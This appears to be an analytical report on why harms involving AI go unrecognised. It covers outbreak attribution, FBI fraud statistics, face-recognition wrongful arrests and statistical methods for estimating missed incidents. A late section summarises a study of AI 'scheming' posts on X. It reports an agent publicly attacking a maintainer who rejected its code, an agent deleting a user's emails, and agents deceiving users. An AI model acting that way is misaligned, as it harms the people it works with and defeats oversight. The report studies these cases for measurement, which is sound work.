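COVID-19 shows how hard it can be to establish even where an outbreak came from. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's expert group concluded that the available evidence favoured a jump from animals to people. It could not rule out a laboratory leak, because China had not shared the genetic sequences of hundreds of early patients or details of safety at laboratories in Wuhan. American intelligence agencies disagree about the source, although most think nobody engineered the virus. An AI-assisted outbreak could stay unexplained for just as long, especially if it began in a country that kept investigators out.

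Health officials can also mistake a deliberate outbreak for an accident. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon gave 751 people salmonella poisoning, but state officials blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. They learned that the poisoning was deliberate about a year later, after the commune's leader accused his deputies and investigators found the same strain in the commune's laboratory.

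Even a plainly deliberate attack can take years to trace to a person. The anthrax that killed five Americans in 2001 came by mail, some of it with threatening letters, so investigators soon knew the attack was deliberate. The FBI took nearly seven years to settle on a suspect, an army scientist who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

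### Tracing engineered DNA

Genetic engineers, like programmers, have habits that software can learn. A laboratory tends to reuse its favourite components and join them in characteristic ways. In 2018 Alec Nielsen and Christopher Voigt of MIT trained a neural network on plasmids, small rings of DNA that laboratories build and share. Given a new plasmid, the network identified the right laboratory 48% of the time and ranked it in the top ten 70% of the time. In a public competition two years later, with more than 1,300 laboratories to choose from, the best entries reached roughly 80% and 95% on the same measures.

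That is accurate enough to produce a useful list of suspects, but the software can identify only laboratories whose work was in its training data. In these tests, those laboratories had all contributed to one public repository. If there were a 30% chance that a pathogen's maker was among them, software whose first guess was right 80% of the time for those laboratories would be right only 24% of the time overall. The tests also used plasmids, not viruses, and presumably none of the laboratories had been trying to hide.

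Even a correct match wouldn't show whether anyone at the laboratory had used AI. A chatbot's advice on how to carry out a step leaves no mark in the DNA. A model that designed part of the sequence might leave a statistical trace, but investigators couldn't count on finding one. As with the VoidLink malware, AI may even make it harder to identify the maker, because people who use the same model may produce similar designs.

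### Would the provider's records settle it?

If the person who made the pathogen used a hosted model, the provider may have deleted the conversation before anyone asked for it. A provider that still had the conversation might prefer to conceal it, since disclosing it would mean admitting that its product had helped kill people on a vast scale. The culprit could also have split his questions between several accounts and companies or, with enough skill, run an open-weight model, which would leave no provider with a record.

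Concealment is probably the least serious of these problems, because courts can order companies to hand over records and employees may talk. The use of an open-weight model is the most serious.

Even a willing provider would struggle to find the right conversation. Once scientists had published the pathogen's genome, the provider could search its logs for related questions, but students, doctors and virologists ask about viruses all the time. Without a suspect's name, the search might flag thousands of innocent people.

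Even if investigators found the right conversation, they couldn't tell from it whether the pathogen's maker had needed AI, since a virologist with twenty years' experience might have used it only to save a few afternoons of reading.

AI involvement would be much easier to establish if investigators caught the culprit. On 1 January 2025 a soldier blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel and died at the scene. Police examined his devices and announced within a week that he had used ChatGPT in his planning. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him information that was already public, so there was still room to dispute whether it had materially contributed to the attack, even though his use of it was clear. Chat histories often stay in an account until the user deletes them, and investigators who have a name and a date can ask a provider for specific records.

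Chat histories could help investigators most in the cases where AI matters most, because amateurs depend on models more than experts do and are probably also more likely to leave their histories intact. But someone who releases a virus could be on another continent before the first patient sees a doctor, so investigators might not find him or his chat history.

People could also blame AI for outbreaks it didn't cause. Natural outbreaks are far more common than engineered ones, but if a new virus appeared a month after the launch of a powerful biology model, people might blame the model because of the timing alone.

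### What 6% of fraud complaints can show

Victims of investment fraud learn of the theft, often when they try to withdraw their money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 72,984 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, with losses of $8.65 billion. Of these complaints, 4,356 (6%) had the label "AI Related", and they accounted for $632 million (7.3%) of the losses.

The label means only that the report mentions AI, so the 6% mostly measures how often victims noticed or suspected AI and mentioned it. The FBI argues that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved, and cites the gap between $632 million and the total as evidence. The gap alone doesn't show this, because it would also exist if most fraudsters didn't use AI.

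The FBI's conclusion is still plausible. A victim might spot a badly made video of a celebrity, but a fluent text message could come from a model or a person. Many of the gangs behind these frauds operate in Southeast Asia and force trafficked people to do the work.

The figures for other crimes also suggest that the label depends on what victims can see. AI came up in 2.7% of complaints about romance scams but only 0.4% of those about phishing and spoofing, where the victim may see only one short message. Criminals can easily write such messages with a language model, so it would be surprising if they used AI so much less for phishing than for investment fraud. But people who report a phishing email may also write shorter complaints, which would leave less room to mention AI.

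Individual cases may be wrongly labeled as involving AI. Some investment frauds promise profits from an AI trading program that doesn't exist, so a complaint about one would mention AI even if the fraudster did everything by hand. A grandmother who sends money to a caller who sounds like her grandson may blame voice cloning when the caller was a person imitating him on a bad line, and nobody can check without a recording of the call.

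If some victims fail to mention AI and others mention it wrongly, very different amounts of AI use could produce the same 6%. Suppose that fraudsters use AI in 40% of cases, that 12% of those victims mention it, and that 2% of the other victims mention it wrongly. AI would then appear in 6% of complaints. It would also appear in 6% if fraudsters used AI in only 5% of cases and 82% of those victims mentioned it, with the same 2% of other victims mentioning it wrongly.

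Some press coverage left out this uncertainty. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the $632 million as confirmed AI-assisted fraud. The true figure is probably higher, but the FBI's number isn't a guaranteed minimum, because it can include mistaken reports.

The FBI's data also doesn't show that AI makes fraud more profitable. The complaints that mentioned AI involved average losses of about $145,000, compared with $117,000 for the rest. AI may help fraudsters take more from each victim, or people who lose more may write more detailed complaints, which are more likely to mention AI. The FBI first used the AI label in 2025, so there is no trend yet. Growing public awareness of AI could later produce an upward trend even if fraudsters change nothing.

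Police who raid a scam office might find proof that it used AI, but they would still have to judge how much difference it made. Investment fraud was already costing Americans billions of dollars a year before ChatGPT existed. AI may mainly let each worker run many more conversations at once. If so, the gang would never have contacted some of its victims without AI, but nobody could tell which ones.

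### How a face-recognition match disappears

When face recognition contributes to a wrongful arrest, the police usually have evidence that it was used, but that evidence may never reach a court. Suppose a detective has a picture of a thief from a shop's camera. He runs it through face-recognition software, which searches a large database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. He puts the top candidate's photo in a line-up with five others and shows the line-up to the shop assistant, who picks the candidate. The detective then asks a judge for a warrant and writes that an eyewitness identified the suspect. This is true, but the judge and the defence lawyer may never learn that the detective first found the suspect through face recognition.

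The witness's choice is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the software selected someone who looks like the thief. Suppose witnesses pick the real culprit 70% of the time, an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time and an innocent lookalike 50% of the time. If the detective initially thought the suspect was 50% likely to be guilty, the witness's choice should raise that to only 58% if the suspect was found by searching for lookalikes, compared with 88% if he was found in some other way.

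Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), count at least seven people whom police wrongfully arrested after line-ups of this kind. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that a false match tainted the photo line-up in the case of Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber accused of a crime in a city he had never visited. Police called the result a 93% match, according to News4Jax (2026). Such a score generally measures how similar two images are, not the chance that they show the same person, and in a large database several strangers might score about as high.

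A bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraud suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face-recognition software and replied with the name Kimberlee Williams. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that software had identified her, but told police in two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, without mentioning software. Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, but she spent six months in jail.

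Her case also shows how much the order in which cases are recognized can differ from the order in which they happened. She was arrested in June 2021 and was fourth by date of arrest, but Yu and Wessler made her the fourteenth person on the ACLU's list in April 2026. Robert Williams's case in Detroit was the first to become widely known but the third by date, because police had arrested two other men in 2019 whose cases came to public attention after his.

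### How many wrongful arrests there are

Counts of the known American cases differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) gives 15 as of 10 June. According to News4Jax, Dillon's lawyers put the number at more than two dozen since 2019, though the ACLU, which published the complaint in his case, uses the figure of 15. The ACLU's count is better documented because the organization has published the names, places and dates of nearly all 15 cases.

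In November a federal judge in Kentucky let another man's lawsuit go ahead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for check fraud, and that prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. He wasn't on the ACLU's April list, so the total may now be 16.

The real number of wrongful arrests is probably much higher. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) found that police had arrested hundreds of people after software connected them to a crime, and that many never knew the software had been used. Most of these people may well have been guilty. But officers often hid the software's role by writing that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means", or by crediting a witness or another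 officer, according to the extract in Slashdot's *US Police Seldom Disclose Use of AI-Powered Facial Recognition, Investigation Finds*. The AI Incident Database files the Post's findings as one collective incident, so anyone who counts its entries will count all these arrests as one.

Most of the known cases also involve people who could prove their innocence. Osorio could show he was somewhere else, and Williams had social media posts that placed her in Oklahoma. An innocent man who spent the evening home alone and accepts a plea bargain to avoid a long sentence will be recorded as guilty.

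Nobody publishes a national count of face-recognition searches by state and local police, so nobody can calculate how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be much more alarming in ten thousand searches than in ten million. Some cities do keep count, and the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports that Detroit's searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, after three known wrongful arrests there.

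The Kentucky judge's ruling that police may not arrest someone on an uncorroborated AI match should prevent some careless arrests. But it also gives detectives a reason to add a line-up, which can hide the match. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams deals with this by barring officers from seeking a warrant based only on a match and a photo line-up, and Indiana has a similar law.

### Which link is missing

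| | Is the harm visible? | Is it known who did it? | Who could show that AI was used? | If AI was used, is its contribution clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Yes, but perhaps not that it was unnatural | Often not | The maker, and perhaps a provider | Only if the maker's own skill is known |
| Investment fraud | Yes, once the money is gone | Seldom | The gang, and perhaps a provider | Seldom, because people can run the same fraud |
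| Wrongful arrest | Only if the person is cleared | Yes, the police | Usually the police | Usually, because the match led police to the person |

Arrests differ from the other two in the last column. Police in Maryland had no other reason to suspect a woman in Oklahoma, so without the false match they would almost certainly not have arrested her. The detectives were also at fault for not checking where she had been, but AI can still contribute materially to a harm that careful people would have prevented.

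The missing evidence is also easiest to get for arrests. A law could require police to tell every defendant whether face recognition had been used to identify them, and most departments could comply from their own files. The law would work less well when an outsider ran the search, as in Williams's case. Disclosure laws wouldn't help with a fraud gang or someone making a virus in secret, so investigators of those crimes depend on raids, confessions and any records an AI provider has kept. Proving AI's role would depend most on catching the culprit in the case of a pandemic, which is also the only one of the three harms likely to kill thousands of people in a single event.

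## Estimating the AI harms that were missed

The ACLU counted 15 wrongful arrests, which could be most of the real total or a small fraction of it. Researchers who study diseases, crimes and deaths at sea also work with incomplete counts, and they have several ways to estimate the number of unrecorded cases. Each method depends on an assumption about why cases go unrecorded, and those assumptions are often wrong for AI harms.

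### Adjusting for exposure

Mengesha and colleagues first state the question in four fixed parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which event to count, and over what period. An analyst studying chatbots and self-harm, for example, has to decide before looking at any data whether to count conversations or deaths.

The analyst then estimates the total harm and the total exposure in two periods, using the best evidence available for each.

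| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Crash reports filed with the American road-safety regulator |
| 2 | Combine several partial sources | Harmful chatbot conversations |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | None of the published cases |
| 4 | Abstain | AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms |

Analysts should abstain from giving an estimate if the experts can't agree or if their range spans more than a factor of 100. The researchers count an abstention as a finding because it shows that current evidence can't support even a rough estimate.

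Each estimate also gets an uncertainty factor. If the estimate is 4 million and the factor is two, the true value has a 95% chance of lying between 2 and 8 million. The researchers use a log-normal distribution, which suits quantities that can't be negative and that an analyst may get wrong by a multiple. They draw many random values for harm and exposure and count how often harm per unit of exposure rises or falls. The harm values can't be lower than the number of cases already in an incident database.

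For chatbots, the researchers chose an uncertainty factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. Harm per conversation then falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. The method lowers these shares because the draws disagree, giving final weights of 59% that use is growing while harm per use falls, 10% that both are growing, and the rest unclassifiable. These percentages are no more reliable than the uncertainty factors, which are the researchers' own rough judgements.

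The paper works through five questions in full but reaches a classification only for chatbots and self-driving cars. It doesn't classify cyberattacks, wrongful arrests or deepfake investment scams. For arrests, the researchers found a figure of about 60,000 face-recognition searches by seven federal agencies over roughly five years, but state and local police run most searches, and nobody totals those. For attacks and scams, exposure means the number of attempts, which is unknown because criminals don't report the ones that fail. The method therefore works best where harms are already fairly visible.

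Surveys can fill part of the gap. Mengesha and colleagues cite research in which only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organization. If the same rate held for cryptocurrency-investment fraud, the FBI's roughly 62,000 complaints for 2025 would imply more than 1.2 million victims. That is probably too high, since people who lose $100,000 are more likely to complain than people who lose $50, and the surveys date from 2005 to 2017. A complaint rate also measures only whether victims report a fraud, not whether they recognize AI's part in it.

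### Comparing years and comparing domains

If the bias in one domain is stable, it cancels out when an analyst compares two years, so the trend is right even if nobody knows q, the recognition probability.

The bias doesn't cancel between domains. Suppose there are 16 recognized chatbot disasters and 12 recognized cyber disasters. If people recognize 80% of the chatbot disasters and 20% of the cyber ones, the real numbers are 20 and 60. The general rule is

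real ratio of A to B = recognized ratio of A to B × (q of B / q of A)

To work out which domain probably had the first real disaster, we need the ratio of the two q's, which we couldn't get even from decades of perfectly consistent records.

Even within a domain, the bias may change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the paper on insuring AI agents, compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use. The incident index averages entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID), lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the use index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

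The paper recalculated the ratio after dropping one or two of the data series, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The result therefore doesn't depend on one odd source, but this check can't reveal a bias that the sources share. The paper lists several biases. People under-report failures as they become more familiar, and the paper says this probably outweighs the extra reports that public interest in AI brings. Companies that spend more on detection find more violations, and their figures include harms they prevented. The number of lawsuits depends partly on how lawyers respond to AI, and businesses have reputational reasons to hide their own failures.

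Under-reporting could explain the whole decline only if the share of incidents that get recorded had fallen by four-fifths in two years. That seems unlikely, though a smaller fall could explain part of the decline. The paper's ratio of OpenAI's moderation figures to messages sent to ChatGPT fell by only about 12% from 2024 to 2025. The drop may have been this small because OpenAI was getting better at finding violations.

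### Counting the overlap between lists

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then checking how many fish in a second catch are marked. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with lists of events.

Suppose one organization lists 120 AI harms and another lists 90, with 60 on both lists. The second list contains half of the first list's cases. If it also contains half of all cases, then its 90 cases are half of the total:

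120 × 90 / 60 = 180

The two lists together contain 150 different cases, so an estimated 30 are on neither.

Medical researchers have used the method to correct a comparison between groups. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) examines ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among people who were in the military during the 1991 Gulf War. Recorded cases gave yearly rates of 0.57 per 100,000 for those deployed to the war and 0.38 for the others. The corrected rates were 0.76 and 0.44. The records had missed a larger share of cases among the deployed, so the correction raised their relative risk from 1.5 to 1.7. A comparison of AI domains needs the same kind of correction, but the result depends on the statistical model. In the ALS study, six models gave estimates of between 40 and 53 cases among the deployed.

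The simple formula works only if both lists cover the same kind of event, contain no false cases, and are matched correctly. If the analyst in the invented example recognized only 45 of the 60 shared cases, the estimate would rise to 240. *Whose Risks Count?* merged AIID, the OECD's monitor and a third catalogue, AIAAIC, into 9,001 incidents, of which 6,129 came only from the monitor. So many unmatched cases would normally suggest that many more are on no list. But the catalogues define incidents slightly differently, and the monitor often splits one event into several entries. Any entries the researchers failed to merge would look like unmatched cases even if the lists had missed nothing.

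The formula also assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption fails for AIID and the OECD's monitor because, as Ezell and colleagues note, both find incidents in news articles. An incident that gets wide coverage will probably be on both lists, while one reported only in a local paper may be on neither.

This makes the estimate too low. Suppose 300 AI harms reach the news, 100 of them prominently and 200 obscurely. The first list includes 80% of the prominent cases and 20% of the obscure ones, or 120 in total. The second includes 70% and 10%, or 90 in total. On average, the lists share 56 prominent cases and 4 obscure ones, or 60 in total. These figures are the same as before, so the formula again gives 180, although the true number is 300.

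Harms that nobody attributed to AI can't appear on either list, so the two lists would look the same even if there were 3,000 such harms. Pooling more lists doesn't solve this if they all have the same requirement. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, for example, drew on three catalogues but defines an incident as something that became public through credible reporting.

With three or more lists, statisticians can allow for some dependence between them. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates how many fatal incidents no system reported, based on which systems reported each known incident. For AI, the extra list would have to collect its cases differently from the existing lists. An incident tracker from MIT wouldn't help, because it reclassifies AIID's own records, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026).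 Reports from the companies that build or use AI systems might help, but *Whose Risks Count?* found that these companies report fewer than 2% of incidents.

A better pair of lists for wrongful arrests might be a police department's log of face-recognition searches and the case files of local public defenders. Neither depends on a journalist reporting the case, and the log would include people who never learned that software had identified them.

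### Setting bounds

An analyst who can't estimate q precisely may still be able to give a range for it. If people recognize between 5% and 50% of the harms in a domain, ten recognized cases imply between 20 and 200 harms in total. Chance widens this range, because a domain that produced ten recognized cases in one period might easily have produced six or sixteen. With a 95% margin for chance, the expected number of harms could be anywhere from about 10 to 370.

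Statisticians call this partial identification, and the economist Charles Manski developed much of the theory. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) lists Manski's bounds among the methods that could test its model of automation risk against incident databases, but it doesn't calculate any bounds.

The top of the range depends on the lowest plausible value of q. If q could be as low as 0.5% instead of 5%, ten cases could represent 2,000 instead of 200. The bottom of the range also depends on false attribution. If three of the ten cases didn't really involve AI, the bottom falls from 20 to 14.

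Bounds on q can show whether the evidence is good enough to tell which of two domains had more disasters. Suppose there are ten recognized chatbot disasters, with q between 0.5 and 0.9, and four recognized cyber disasters, with q between 0.05 and 0.5. Dividing each count by q gives 11 to 20 real chatbot disasters and 8 to 80 real cyber disasters. The ranges overlap, so either domain could have had more. The chance that the first real disaster was a cyberattack could be anywhere from 29% to 88%.

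Sometimes an upper limit on q can replace an exact value. If someone showed that people recognize at most 15% of AI cyber disasters, the four recognized cases would imply at least 27 in total, more than the highest figure for chatbots. With so few recognized cases, however, the ranges would overlap again after allowing for chance.

### Searching public posts

Users sometimes publish evidence that no journalist covers. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for signs of scheming, where an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers don't share. They collected posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation.

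| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a quick screening by a language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

In some of the 698 incidents, the AI disobeyed without hiding it, and the evidence for most of the 698 is moderate. The model gave 516 of them the minimum score of 5 and none a 9. The only 8 went to an incident in which a volunteer for a widely used software library rejected an agent's code, and the agent then published a blog post attacking him. In a test on 52 posts, the model agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other.

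According to the study, AIID captured only a small fraction of these incidents. This is good evidence that a news-based database misses most minor incidents of this kind, but it doesn't show how many incidents there were. Posts on X may undercount them. Many X users are technology professionals whose employers may forbid them to share transcripts, and other users may not realize that anything unusual has happened. If an agent deceives its user successfully, the user has nothing to post. The study may also overcount incidents, because some screenshots may be fake and some apparent scheming may be ordinary error. It also treats the outage at Amazon as an AI agent's misaligned action, although Amazon disputes that account.

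Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. Growing discussion therefore probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the increase could reflect more capable models, wider use of agents, a greater tendency to scheme or a change in what people report. They can't calculate a rate because they don't know the total number of interactions. They conclude that only developers' internal monitoring data could show how far the true number of incidents exceeds their count.

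Public posts could serve as a second list for capture-recapture, since they reach the public without a journalist. But they aren't fully independent of news reports, because journalists also read X. One incident, in which an agent deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts, and an incident that widely discussed is likely to reach the news too.

### Auditing ordinary accidents

The most direct way to measure q is to take a random sample of harms that nobody has connected with AI and investigate each one thoroughly. Suppose a country's hospitals record 20,000 serious incidents in a year as unrelated to AI and 50 as caused by it. Auditors examine a random 400 of the 20,000 and find that AI contributed materially to four. That 1% rate implies about 200 missed cases. If the 50 recognized cases are genuine, the hospitals recognized 50 of about 250 cases, or 20%.

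The estimate rests on only four cases, so the margin of error is wide. The number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 510, and q from 9% to 48%. These ranges are still much better than a guess, and a larger sample would narrow them. The sample has to be random, because auditors who pick suspicious-looking cases will overestimate how many were missed.

A cheaper approach is to use software to look for the missed cases. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife--Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) uses other details in crash files to estimate how many road crashes involved animals, without relying on whether the police recorded one. Real crash files don't show which records are wrong, so the researchers relabelled up to 75% of the confirmed animal crashes as ordinary ones and tested whether the method could recover the true share. For AI harms, such software would have to learn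 from recognized cases and might miss those that look different, such as attacks by careful hackers if it was trained on attacks by careless ones.

Human auditors can miss cases too, especially if the logs are gone. They would then overestimate q, most of all in the domains with the worst records. One remedy is to add some cases known to involve AI to the audit, with the obvious evidence removed. If the hospital auditors caught only 60% of these, the estimate of missed cases would rise from 200 to about 330, and q would fall to 13%.

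An audit of accidents also starts from harms that somebody has noticed, so it measures only AI attribution. To measure detection, investigators have to start from the AI's records and look for harm, as Anthropic did when it reviewed its old test runs. This kind of review can't cover open-weight models that people run privately. For hosted models, log reviews and audits together could in principle measure all of q.

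Nobody appears to have measured q across several AI domains. A useful comparison would apply the same severity threshold and the same test of material contribution in each domain, and the auditors would need access to police files, company logs and classified military records. They would also have to study large harms separately, because the recognition rate for minor hospital errors may be a poor guide to the rate for disasters. Disasters are rare enough that sampling might be unnecessary. A country with a few dozen accidents and attacks a year that each kill at least ten people could check every one for AI involvement before the logs expire.
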